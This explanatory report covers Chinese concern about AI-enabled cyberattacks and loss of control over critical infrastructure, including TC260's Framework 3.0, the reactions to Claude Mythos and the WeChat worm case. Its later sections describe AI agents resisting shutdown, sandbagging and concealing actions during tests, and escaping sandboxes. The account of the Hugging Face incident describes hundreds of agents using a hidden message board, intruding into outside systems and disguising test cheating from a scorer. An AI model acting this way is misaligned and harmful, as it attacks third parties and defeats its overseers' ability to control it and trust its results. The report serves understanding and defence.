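# Chinese concern with AI-enabled cyber incidents and loss of control over critical infrastructure

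## Chinese terms, institutions and the meaning of critical infrastructure

Chinese officials, standards bodies and researchers increasingly warn that artificial intelligence could cause serious cyber incidents that could damage power, water, finance or transport. The warnings cover both attacks that people carry out with AI and harm that an AI system does beyond its instructions. Until recently, policymakers in Beijing paid more attention to nearer problems, such as deepfakes and the safety of children. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the hacking ability of the best AI models had changed how they saw the dangers. The head of China's spy agency had warned that week that AI could jeopardise national security. Kevin Xu, a technology investor based in the United States, told AFP that AI systems acting without human oversight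 would rank very high among the government's cybersecurity worries. But Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, said officials still see AI as something like electricity or the car, useful and manageable through regulation, though recent incidents and jumps in capability have made it a higher priority.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning the absence of accidents, and security, meaning protection from attack. English speakers distinguish the two, using "safety" for aviation and "security" for airports, as the Center for AI Policy noted in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). *Anquan* does not exactly match either English word, and *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a chapter in comparative semantics, treats the English, German and Chinese terms as similar but different concepts.

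Translating *anquan* as either "safety" or "security" can mislead. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes a non-binding guide to AI risks. On the cover of the 2026 edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, *anquan* is "Safety" in the English title and part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name just below. The English text of the 2024 edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, switches from "security" to "safety" within a single passage on principles. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, prints both words with a slash, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

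In Chinese, hacking and runaway AI are both *anquan* risks, so an official can list them together without having to argue that they belong together. An English-speaking government, by contrast, can easily leave hacking to its cybersecurity agency and runaway AI to a separate circle of AI safety researchers. In May 2026, an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, listed privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and loss of control over behaviour together in the agency's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The official traced all three to the high autonomy and broad permissions of AI agents. The grouping also has a technical basis, because an agent with broad permissions can do damage whether it has been hijacked or has made a mistake.

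*Anquan* also covers politics, which is the main reason to read Chinese documents about it with caution. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines standards that the CAC released in March 2025 in the name of AI safety. Developers must test a model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and refresh the bank every month. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of the Party's "core socialist values" at the top. One set of sample questions, which a body involved in the drafting helped to write, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. China Media Project concludes that Western observers who take "AI safety" to mean a shared worry about catastrophe are partly imagining the agreement.

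Sheehan and Singer (2025) concede much of this in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They write that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect that to continue. But they also found new attention to openly released models, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control in the 2025 version of the Framework. The two readings are compatible. A promise of AI *anquan* may concern censorship, hacking or a system that nobody can stop, and readers can tell which only from the particular risks and measures in the document.

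### What counts as critical information infrastructure

Chinese law calls the systems at stake "critical information infrastructure". Article 2 of the Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations, in force since 1 September 2021, defines this category to include important network facilities and information systems in public telecommunications and information services, energy, transport, water, finance, public services, e-government, and defence science and industry. It also covers other important systems whose destruction, loss of function or data leakage "may gravely harm" national security, the economy and people's livelihood, or the public interest, in the *Translation* (2021) by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

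The Chinese text of China's State Council's *关键信息基础设施安全保护条例* (2021) links the listed sectors to the test of grave harm with a phrase meaning "as well as others that". Taken literally, this wording applies the test only to systems outside those sectors, but the transport ministry has applied it inside them too. China's Ministry of Transport's *公路水路关键信息基础设施安全保护管理办法* (2023), which covers roads and waterways, counts a system as critical only if its failure or a leak from it could do grave harm, so an online ferry timetable does not qualify merely because ferries are transport.

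Each sector's regulator decides which systems count as critical information infrastructure. It writes its own identification rules, which must consider how much the sector's core business depends on a system, how much harm a failure or leak could do, and how other sectors would be affected. It then notifies the operator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. *《关键信息基础设施安全保护条例》速读* (段, 蔡 and 汪, 2021), by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, points out that an operator's own opinion of its status does not count and that regulators need not publish the result. It suggests secrecy as the likely reason. Outsiders sometimes have to infer the status from what the government does. DigiChina's *After 5 Years, China's Cybersecurity Rules for Critical Infrastructure Come Into Focus* (2021) recounts how the ride-hailing company DiDi turned out to be an operator of critical information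 infrastructure when the government opened a cybersecurity review of it under rules that applied only to such operators. For most Chinese companies, outsiders therefore cannot check whether a given incident struck critical information infrastructure in the legal sense.

The legal category, critical information infrastructure, only partly overlaps with operational technology, the engineers' term for computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines, switches and safety systems. The controller of a turbine in a large power station may well be both. A bank's payment ledger can be critical information infrastructure even though it runs no machinery. A bakery's oven controller is operational technology, but no regulator would designate it as critical. The distinction is easy to miss in warnings about "infrastructure", because a data leak meets the legal test as readily as a blackout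 does.

### Who does what

The CAC is the central institution and belongs to both the Party and the state. It co-signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. China Media Project places it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department, which helps to explain why political content ranks so high in its standards. Two technical bodies work under the CAC. TC260 writes standards and drafted all three versions of the Framework. CNCERT, the National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center, released the 2025 version jointly with TC260. Sheehan and Singer found that contributors to that version included leading laboratories, universities and companies, among them Alibaba and Huawei, so it reflects the views of experts beyond the regulator's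 own staff.

The CAC only coordinates the protection of critical information infrastructure. The Ministry of Public Security guides and supervises this work, while the regulators of energy, finance, transport and other sectors oversee their own operators. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecommunications and leads the effort to bring AI into factories. Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), publishes research on AI risk and runs an AI safety benchmark. According to ChinAI, the first edition of that benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

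The Ministry of State Security, the spy agency whose chief gave the warning in September 2026, has a narrower formal role in this field than the publicity might suggest. Under the Regulations, state security authorities help vet people in sensitive posts at infrastructure operators and share responsibility with the police for preventing and combating crimes against these systems.

DigiChina describes long-standing differences over cybersecurity between the CAC, the two security ministries and MIIT, and lists them among the reasons China created the CAC in 2014. A warning from one of these agencies is therefore good evidence of what that agency thinks, but weaker evidence of a settled government view.

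### Laws, rules, standards and guidance

Chinese documents about AI differ greatly in legal force. National laws, which the legislature passes, rank highest, followed by the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, and then the departmental rules of single ministries. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), available in English from China Daily, sets this ranking. Critical infrastructure is subject to binding rules at all three levels: the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017; the State Council's 2021 Regulations under that law; and the transport ministry's 2023 measures, which cite both as their basis. An operator that neglects its duties under the Regulations faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan if it refuses to correct the fault or causes harm by it.

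Standards are technical specifications, some mandatory but most only recommended. Recommended standards gain force when a regulator makes compliance a condition of something a company needs. According to China Media Project, developers cannot legally launch a public AI model in China without filing it with the CAC and meeting the CAC's standards. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubted in its *Translation Snapshot* that firms racing to release new models would always follow the standards, and noted that the standards body had become less open about its work.

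Much of the evidence about Chinese concern with AI-enabled cyber incidents is guidance, which has the least force. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the Framework. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), compared version 3.0 to a ruler. It is not compulsory, but regulators can measure a company against it. Guidance also tends to become binding. Within four months of the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States does with its own voluntary framework. Legislation may also follow. According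 to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the State Council's plan for 2026 calls for faster work on it. Until then, a passage in the Framework is good evidence of what Chinese experts and officials fear and may soon require, but not that any power company has changed how it works.

### Agents, open models and three kinds of case

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools, whereas a chatbot only replies in text. In May 2026, the CAC, MIIT and the state planning commission issued guidelines that officially defined agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the English of Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and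 run on suitable hardware; Chinese documents usually call it open-source. According to TC260, users can remove or bypass the safety mechanisms of such models, and the developer cannot repair every copy once a flaw is found.

These terms let us distinguish three things that Chinese warnings often conflate. TC260 discusses all three in Framework 3.0, but in separate places.

In the first, a person uses AI to attack. TC260 warns that attackers can now launch complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and can even build and spread weapons that run by themselves. This is misuse, and the human intent is the same as in older kinds of hacking.

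In the second, an AI system exceeds its task. TC260 describes an agent that pursues a legitimate goal but oversteps the rules and attacks a computer system nobody told it to attack. At worst, TC260 says, this could cause a large cyber incident without warning. OpenAI reported a similar incident in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. During internal tests of hacking ability, its agents escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they had no instruction to target it.

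In the third, AI that runs infrastructure fails, which can happen without an attack. TC260 describes AI-controlled robots and other machines that halt production or injure people because they misread their surroundings or act on a hallucination. Software without a body can also fail. Huanqiu's commentary on the May guidelines, *经济热点快评|为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?*, mentions faulty automatic trades and errors in dispatching equipment. The government's guidelines, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, increase this exposure by encouraging the use of agents for power dispatch, grid maintenance and traffic control, all in sectors that the 2021 Regulations protect.

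Some incidents are hard to classify as either misuse or autonomous attacks. Huanqiu also reports that planted instructions could induce agents such as OpenClaw, which came into wide use in 2026, to launch cyberattacks. This would be misuse because someone ordered the attack, even though the agent's owner did not. A useful test is whether any person chose the target. If someone did, the attack is misuse, however much of the work the machine performed. Otherwise, it is an autonomous attack.

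Neither label shows whether anyone has lost control, meaning that the people responsible can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system. If an agent enters someone else's network by mistake but stops when first told to, it has exceeded its task, but its operators still control it. A criminal who releases a self-spreading program and cannot call it back has lost control of it, even though it initially did exactly what he wanted.

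## Attacks by people who use AI

Chinese officials and engineers who fear that people will use AI to carry out cyberattacks usually argue that it finds software flaws faster than human experts can and can then link several flaws into a complete attack. Because AI supplies most of the expertise, they say, people with little skill can attack too. In their view, defenders fall behind because they have to find, test and install a repair for each flaw.

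Zhu Wenlei, who runs the Chinese security company Chaitin, argued for the first two steps at a forum in September 2026. He said that finding a valuable flaw used to take a few top experts a long time, and that others could not easily repeat their work. Since 2025, he said, the work has been shifting from skilled individuals to an industrial process. Cui and Wang (2026), in *从被动防御向主动协同、智能防御转变*, also report his forecast that attackers will link the stages of an attack and set large numbers of agents to work on them around the clock. Part of this had already happened in a laboratory. According to *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* (2026), from the American Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), engineers using the Mythos model of the American company Anthropic would wake to "a complete, working exploit", a program that takes advantage of a flaw.

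TC260 covers the third and fourth steps in two clauses of Framework 3.0. Clause 2.2.3(a), on the spread of attack capability, contains the warning about attackers who need only ordinary language. TC260 expects AI to make attacks larger, more persistent and harder to notice. In clause 2.2.3(b), on lagging defence, it says that conventional protection faces what it calls structural failure, because this protection relies on fixed rules and samples of known attacks, while AI helps attacks adapt. TC260 adds that the uneven development of AI upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. It names no country but presumably has the American lead in mind.

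At the same September forum, Yang Xiaoning, Huawei's global cybersecurity officer, gave the best figure for the lag. He said that attackers and defenders now compete within hours, while the industry takes about 43 days on average to repair a high-risk flaw. Software flaws have also overtaken stolen logins as the main way in. Huawei sells security products and gains from alarm, and an industry average may not hold for power or water companies. The lag may also be temporary. Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, told the forum that China should build its own security agents and a national defence system driven by AI. If machines can repair flaws as fast as other machines find them, the fourth step of the argument fails.

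### Chinese reactions to Claude Mythos

Chinese researchers warned about AI-enabled attacks well before any model could do what they feared. Fang, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *人工智能赋能网络攻击的安全威胁及应对策略*, predicted attacks that would adapt to their surroundings, cooperate without central direction and evolve by themselves. They advised China to strengthen its AI systems for both attack and defence, partly to match others' capabilities.

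By early 2026, foreign policy specialists shared this worry. In March, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, which examined how terrorists and transnational criminal groups might misuse advanced AI. The centre had discussed the subject in Munich in February with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation.

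On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them.

The first Chinese commentary was partly about business. Ten days after the announcement, the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) (China Electronics News) reported that people in the industry were comparing Mythos to a nuclear weapon. It predicted that sales of traditional products would fall and smaller companies would come under pressure, but that demand for intelligent defence would grow and Chinese companies with their own security models would benefit markedly.

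From 17 to 19 April, the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others at the Royal Society in London. In a joint statement, they warned that if current trends continue, non-state actors with limited technical ability could within a year have some of the means of attack that only states have had. They expected an unprecedented risk to critical infrastructure and national security (清华大学智能产业研究院, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). They asked countries to act together because such attackers threaten all of them.

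Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argued in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026) that models like Mythos are powerful enough to penetrate finance, energy, telecommunications and defence. But Li was chiefly worried about who had been given the model. Anthropic presented restricted access as a precaution against misuse. Li called the result "an exclusive AI club" that leaves most countries out, and concluded that China needs advanced AI that it controls.

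Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, told an industry conference in June that he expected attacks on much of China's key infrastructure to become frequent over the next few years. *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾”* (Ma, 2026), a report for the state-run *Global Times*, also quotes him as saying that without a new response, China faces a second period of "one-way transparency", in which outsiders can see the weaknesses of Chinese systems and China cannot. He said that China must have its own Mythos. At the same conference, Chinese security companies, technology suppliers and infrastructure operators launched "Rock Shield", a joint defence plan that the newspaper likened to Glasswing.

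Zhou sells the kind of protection he recommends. He also leaves out that a fix to widely used software protects anyone who installs it, including users in China. The worry is more reasonable for software that only China uses, which Glasswing's members had little reason to examine.

By July, discussion had turned to what would happen when a Chinese company matched Mythos. *China's Mythos Moment* (2026), from ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, cites a promise by Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, to do this before the end of the year. The newsletter's writers disagreed about whether Beijing would allow the release of such a model, but they saw a danger to China if it did. Criminals or terrorists with enough computing power could use an open-weight model against Chinese targets, and China's state-owned companies have "notoriously poor cybersecurity".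 On this view, a Chinese model as capable as Mythos would close the gap that Li and Zhou complained of, but it could also help people attack China.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published the most senior Chinese warning on 13 September 2026, in the CAC's journal *China Cyberspace*. His title promises a security barrier for AI and also its "Sound and Orderly Development", in the translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen opens with President Xi Jinping's guidance, and the first point he takes from it is that AI is a strategic technology that China must develop. The dangers come later. The Chinese text in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives six, in this order:

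1. Political security. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up antagonism, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
2. Cyber attack and defence. AI speeds up the discovery of flaws and the writing of malicious software.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign spies collect data with AI, Chinese users give sensitive information to foreign AI products, and open-source agents such as OpenClaw can expose a device to remote control.
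4. Unequal development. Countries with a lead in AI use export controls, technical standards and closed products to hold others back.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms, corrupted data and automated decisions for which nobody clearly answers are outrunning the law.
6. War. AI is changing how armies find and strike targets, as in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran.

Chen's first heading is politics, which also comes first in the CAC's standards. His second is cyberattack, ahead of espionage, although catching spies is central to his ministry's work. None of his six headings is loss of control, which TC260 treated as a core risk in the Framework published the next day. Chen attributes the cyberattacks he discusses to "some countries and organizations", so he is warning about misuse.

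Chen cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that hacking has entered a phase of "vulnerability industrialization, fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI" (English wording from Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He says some countries and organisations can now find flaws in bulk, link them into attack routes and complete complex operations. He argues that this makes attacks much cheaper and easier, which poses serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure.

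Chen offers little evidence of the danger to infrastructure, which he infers from what the models can do. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, observes that Chen gives no example of an attack, and Martin adds that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. The passage mentions no sector or damaged system. The inference is sensible up to a point, but actual damage would also require an attacker with access, a flaw in the right system and a defender who fails to notice.

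The security minister had already warned in 2023 of growing cyber risks to transport, energy, finance and communications infrastructure, according to Liu in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*. In September 2025 he told readers of a CAC magazine that the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity was foreign pressure on its technology industry and its international cooperation, according to Jiang (2025) in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*. The 2026 article repeats both complaints, but the new models gave him a concrete reason to say that attacks themselves had changed.

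Chen does not discuss China's own use of AI in hacking. Beijing routinely denies conducting offensive operations, though Western researchers have attributed many to it. Days earlier, Anthropic had described Chinese-speaking operators who used Claude to search for flaws. Martin also recalls leaked technical documents that appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on the infrastructure of neighbouring countries. The omission does not make Chen wrong about the American models, but his article leaves out China's apparent part in the same contest.

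### What Chinese tests have measured

Chen's two examples support his point about powerful states better than his point about cheap attacks. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public when it announced the model, so an unskilled criminal could not sign up for it. Such criminals would more likely use open-weight models, several of which Chinese organisations have tested.

In November 2025, CAICT published security tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It looked both for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as help with malicious software. The models had to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code in words. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China (2025) gives the results in detail:

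| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-experts ask for attack code | Working code in 32.7% of attempts |
| Generated code that could do real harm without changes | 9.5% of outputs |
| More advanced attempts to get round the safeguards | Models refused fewer than 40% |
| Requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes | Models resisted 53.7% |

These figures support the third step of the argument, that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. They are much weaker evidence about attacks on infrastructure, because code that works in a test may still fail against a defended network, and anyone who obtains it still has to get into the network, avoid discovery and know what to do next.

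Another Chinese study from the same period did test models against defences. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench, in which a model has to work through networks of several computers without knowing in advance which are vulnerable. Some of the seven leading models they tested succeeded on simple tasks with a single flaw, but performance fell sharply on larger networks, and no model got past a real defensive product. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. In late 2025, then, Chinese tests had found that models had weak safeguards but were also fairly weak attackers. Anthropic announced Mythos a few months later, and the best models are no longer weak attackers.

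Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks changes over time by assigning models a Risk Index in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. An early report, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that the highest index for cyber offence had risen 31% in a year. Scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low, although they included some of the most capable models, so the index evidently reflects safeguards as well as ability. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell.

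On 29 May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. These findings can both be true if the models' abilities grew faster than their safeguards. But Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform in July, and a change of method can also change an index, so it would be unwise to add the August rise to the earlier 31%.

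### The worm that could have spread through WeChat

In September 2026 Calif, a small security company in California, announced that it had used AI to build a WeChat worm, a program that spreads from device to device by itself. Nearly everyone in China uses WeChat, for payments and official business as well as messages. The worm spread through the app's calls and could take over an account in seconds, whether or not the owner answered. Calif showed it passing between three of its own phones and estimated that attackers could compromise more than a billion phones or accounts. AFP more cautiously put the number at millions.

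The speed matters more to the argument than the size of the estimate. Working with AI, Calif found the flaw and wrote its first working attack in about two days, then built the worm in another week. According to the company's *WeWorm* (2026), a project on this scale used to take a larger team months. AI can now do most of the work, though Calif's researchers chose the target and decided how to test it safely. This is strong evidence for the first two steps of the argument but weaker evidence for the third, because the researchers were professionals and a beginner with the same model might not have known where to look.

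Nobody attacked WeChat's users. Calif reported the flaw to Tencent, WeChat's owner, in July, two months before the public heard of it, and Tencent issued a fix, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI-Built "WeWorm" Threat Exposed as Tencent Patches WeChat Vulnerability* (2026). Capelouto (2026), in *US firm alerts WeChat to AI hacking tool*, called the bug "potentially devastating", which is fair, since one successful call could start a chain of others. The attack could spread only if the attacker was already among the victim's contacts, which Calif considered a small obstacle.

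The case only partly supports Zhou Hongyi's fear of one-way transparency. Americans using AI saw a weakness in a system China depends on before its owner had repaired it, but they then told the owner. Xie Zongbo, a man in Shanghai, suggested to AFP that the discovery might even be "a good thing" because it led to a repair. The outcome depended on who found the flaw first, since another finder might have sold or used it.

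### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

AI may have made cyberattacks faster and cheaper without making them novel, although Chen's phrase "new phase" suggests that it has changed their nature. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without advanced models like Mythos, which were often expensive and hard to obtain. Calif writes that well-funded attackers have long had the capabilities it demonstrated on WeChat.

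Attacks had also not risen as fast as ability by the time Chen wrote. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI could reshape cyber operations within months. Reports of software flaws then reached record levels, but Martin wrote in mid-September that nobody had observed a proportionate increase in attacks. The record reporting is partly good news, because owners can fix a flaw only once they know about it.

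Most of the Chinese argument holds despite the objection, because its first three steps concern speed, cost and skill, and do not require a new kind of attack. Old methods can do far more damage when many more people can use them, and more often. An electricity company that could once expect a few competent intruders a year would be harder to defend if it faced one every day, even if each used a familiar method.

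The objection has more force against the fourth step, lagging defence. If the flaws are of familiar kinds, familiar precautions should still work against them. TC260 expects traditional protection to fail structurally, but its clause concerns protection that relies on recognising known attacks, which prompt repair does not. By Huawei's figure of 43 days, however, much of the industry does not repair flaws promptly. The lack of novelty should therefore reassure operators that keep their systems up to date, but much less so those that cannot. It is also little comfort against the attacker Chen and Li fear, a state with the best model available, which could find flaws that nobody else knows about and that have no repair yet.

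## Attacks that an AI system begins on its own

An autonomous cyberattack is one that an AI system begins or extends to a target that no human ordered it to attack. For example, an agent extends an attack if someone sends it against one company and it goes on to attack that company's supplier. If people chose the target, the attack is misuse, even if the agent needs very little direction. This was the case in late October and early November 2026, when attackers ran an agent against the American AI company Perplexity for two weeks, looking for credentials that would let them use leading AI models. According to the technology column *用AI做自动化渗透测试，现在技术已经发展到啥程度了？* (数码风物志, 2026), the agent switched accounts and changed its approach by itself. While working against another company, it created 276 tasks for itself in 19.5 hours.

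### Hard cases

If a user asks an agent for a statistic and the agent breaks into a research institute's database to get it, the attack is autonomous, because the user had a legitimate goal and ordered no attack. An attack on a stranger's system is also autonomous if the user asked for hacking practice, because the order covered only the practice target. This is true even if the agent mistook the real system for part of the exercise, since nobody ordered an attack on a real system. Wei Songjiang, writing in 虎嗅网's *OpenAI 智能体 Hugging Face 入侵事件观察* (2026), attributes incidents involving Anthropic's Claude to this kind of mistake by Claude, whose instructions had wrongly stated that there was no internet access.

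When an agent attacks because it followed instructions planted in a web page, the attack is misuse, since whoever planted the instructions ordered it. *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors*, by the security company Irregular, likewise separates agents that an attacker has redirected from agents that take offensive action "without ever being directed to do so". TC260 also lists injected instructions and hijacked goals separately from autonomous attacks.

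But an AI system may also be the source of the planted instruction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents passed orders to one another while breaking into Hugging Face. In a British test that month, an agent tried to leave malicious instructions where other AI tools might pick them up. No person chose the target in either case, so these attacks count as autonomous, even if one agent was following another's order.

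If an operator tells an agent to attack any vulnerable system it can find, the attack is misuse, even though the operator never named the victim. A person can choose targets by description as well as by name, and this order covers every vulnerable system the agent finds. Reading the definition so literally that the attack counts as autonomous would understate the operator's role. If the operator told the agent to spare hospitals and it attacked one anyway, the attack on the hospital would be autonomous. This classification does not settle who is legally responsible.

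An AI system can break the rules of a test without carrying out an attack. In August 2026 the company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had escaped a restricted hacking test and copied the answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) stresses that the model attacked nobody. The test environment belonged to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Frontier Security questioned Moonshot's internal safeguards and AISI blamed the test's setup, but neither explanation involves the model breaking into anyone's system.

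### What Framework 3.0 warns of

In clause 2.2.3(c) of the Framework, TC260 warns about an agent that oversteps the rules while pursuing a legitimate task. It says such an agent decides on its own to attack and carries out the attack by itself, which at worst could cause a large cyber incident without warning.

TC260 does not explain why such an attack would come "without warning", but the reason is probably that the agent was given a legitimate task. Defenders can often learn something about hostile groups in advance, such as their motives, past victims and tools. An agent started for a harmless purpose has no such history, and its own operator may not expect it to attack anyone.

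The same behaviour appears earlier in the Framework, in clause 2.1.1(d), as a fault in the model. There TC260 describes models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round protections, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. The later clause describes a possible result of this fault. TC260 gives supporting evidence for each clause in a boxed text.

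The first box, on unintended autonomous behaviour, draws on industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown program. Others, once they detected that they were being tested, deliberately did worse on a task or concealed what they had done. Still others broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to raise their test scores. TC260 names no company, but the last example closely fits the Hugging Face incident. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and the results of safety tests harder to trust. The point about tests affects all the others, because a model that behaves differently during tests can pass them and still be dangerous.

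The second box explains how faulty reasoning can become an attack. Models have become much better at reasoning about code and planning long tasks, and people now give agents access to networks, programs and files. TC260 argues that abnormal reasoning can turn directly into a real operation where isolation, live monitoring and limits on behaviour are too weak. It adds that in research and testing, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, broken the limits of their test environments and connected to outside networks.

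TC260 therefore argues that the danger arises when a capable model has broad permissions and weak controls. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that version 3.0 focuses more on agents because, since late 2025, large models have gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks. He said that an agent's actions in virtual space can now affect the physical world.

### The Hugging Face incident

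In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with a test called ExploitGym. An agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. To see what the models could do at their best, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some had no known solution.

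In May, before the test, agents in training found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw signs of both late that month, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Their staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

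METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that the public had until then thought one or two agents were involved. OpenAI's report gave no number, but the company confirmed METR's.

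Some agents looked for flaws or credentials while others coordinated, and one sent hundreds of assignments to the rest. On 9 July an agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and the agents later used it as a base. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials publicly exposed online, and the next day agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. They reached dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 separate actions over roughly four and a half days, according to 虎嗅网.

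Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, before OpenAI had linked it to OpenAI's own tests. Cyber Daily quotes Hugging Face as saying that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been predicting. The evidence on Hugging Face's servers showed that an agent was at work but did not rule out that someone had sent it.

Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July. It found the link to Hugging Face the next day and announced it on 21 July. An unreleased research model had carried out most of the activity. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that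 early reports had blamed, accounted for roughly 5%.

### What the agents sought

In July OpenAI had said that its models went to great lengths to obtain the solution to a test. METR later concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the automatic scorer worked, and only secondarily for answers. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. But they inferred from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag and would fail them for cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate.

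The inference was wrong. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the agents could have submitted their flags at the start and received the same scores without the intrusion.

METR found no sign that the agents had set out to harm Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, the agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they saw the shared search for a way to cheat as useful, and because they tended to help other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another stopped because nobody had asked it to attack an outside company, but continued after a different agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

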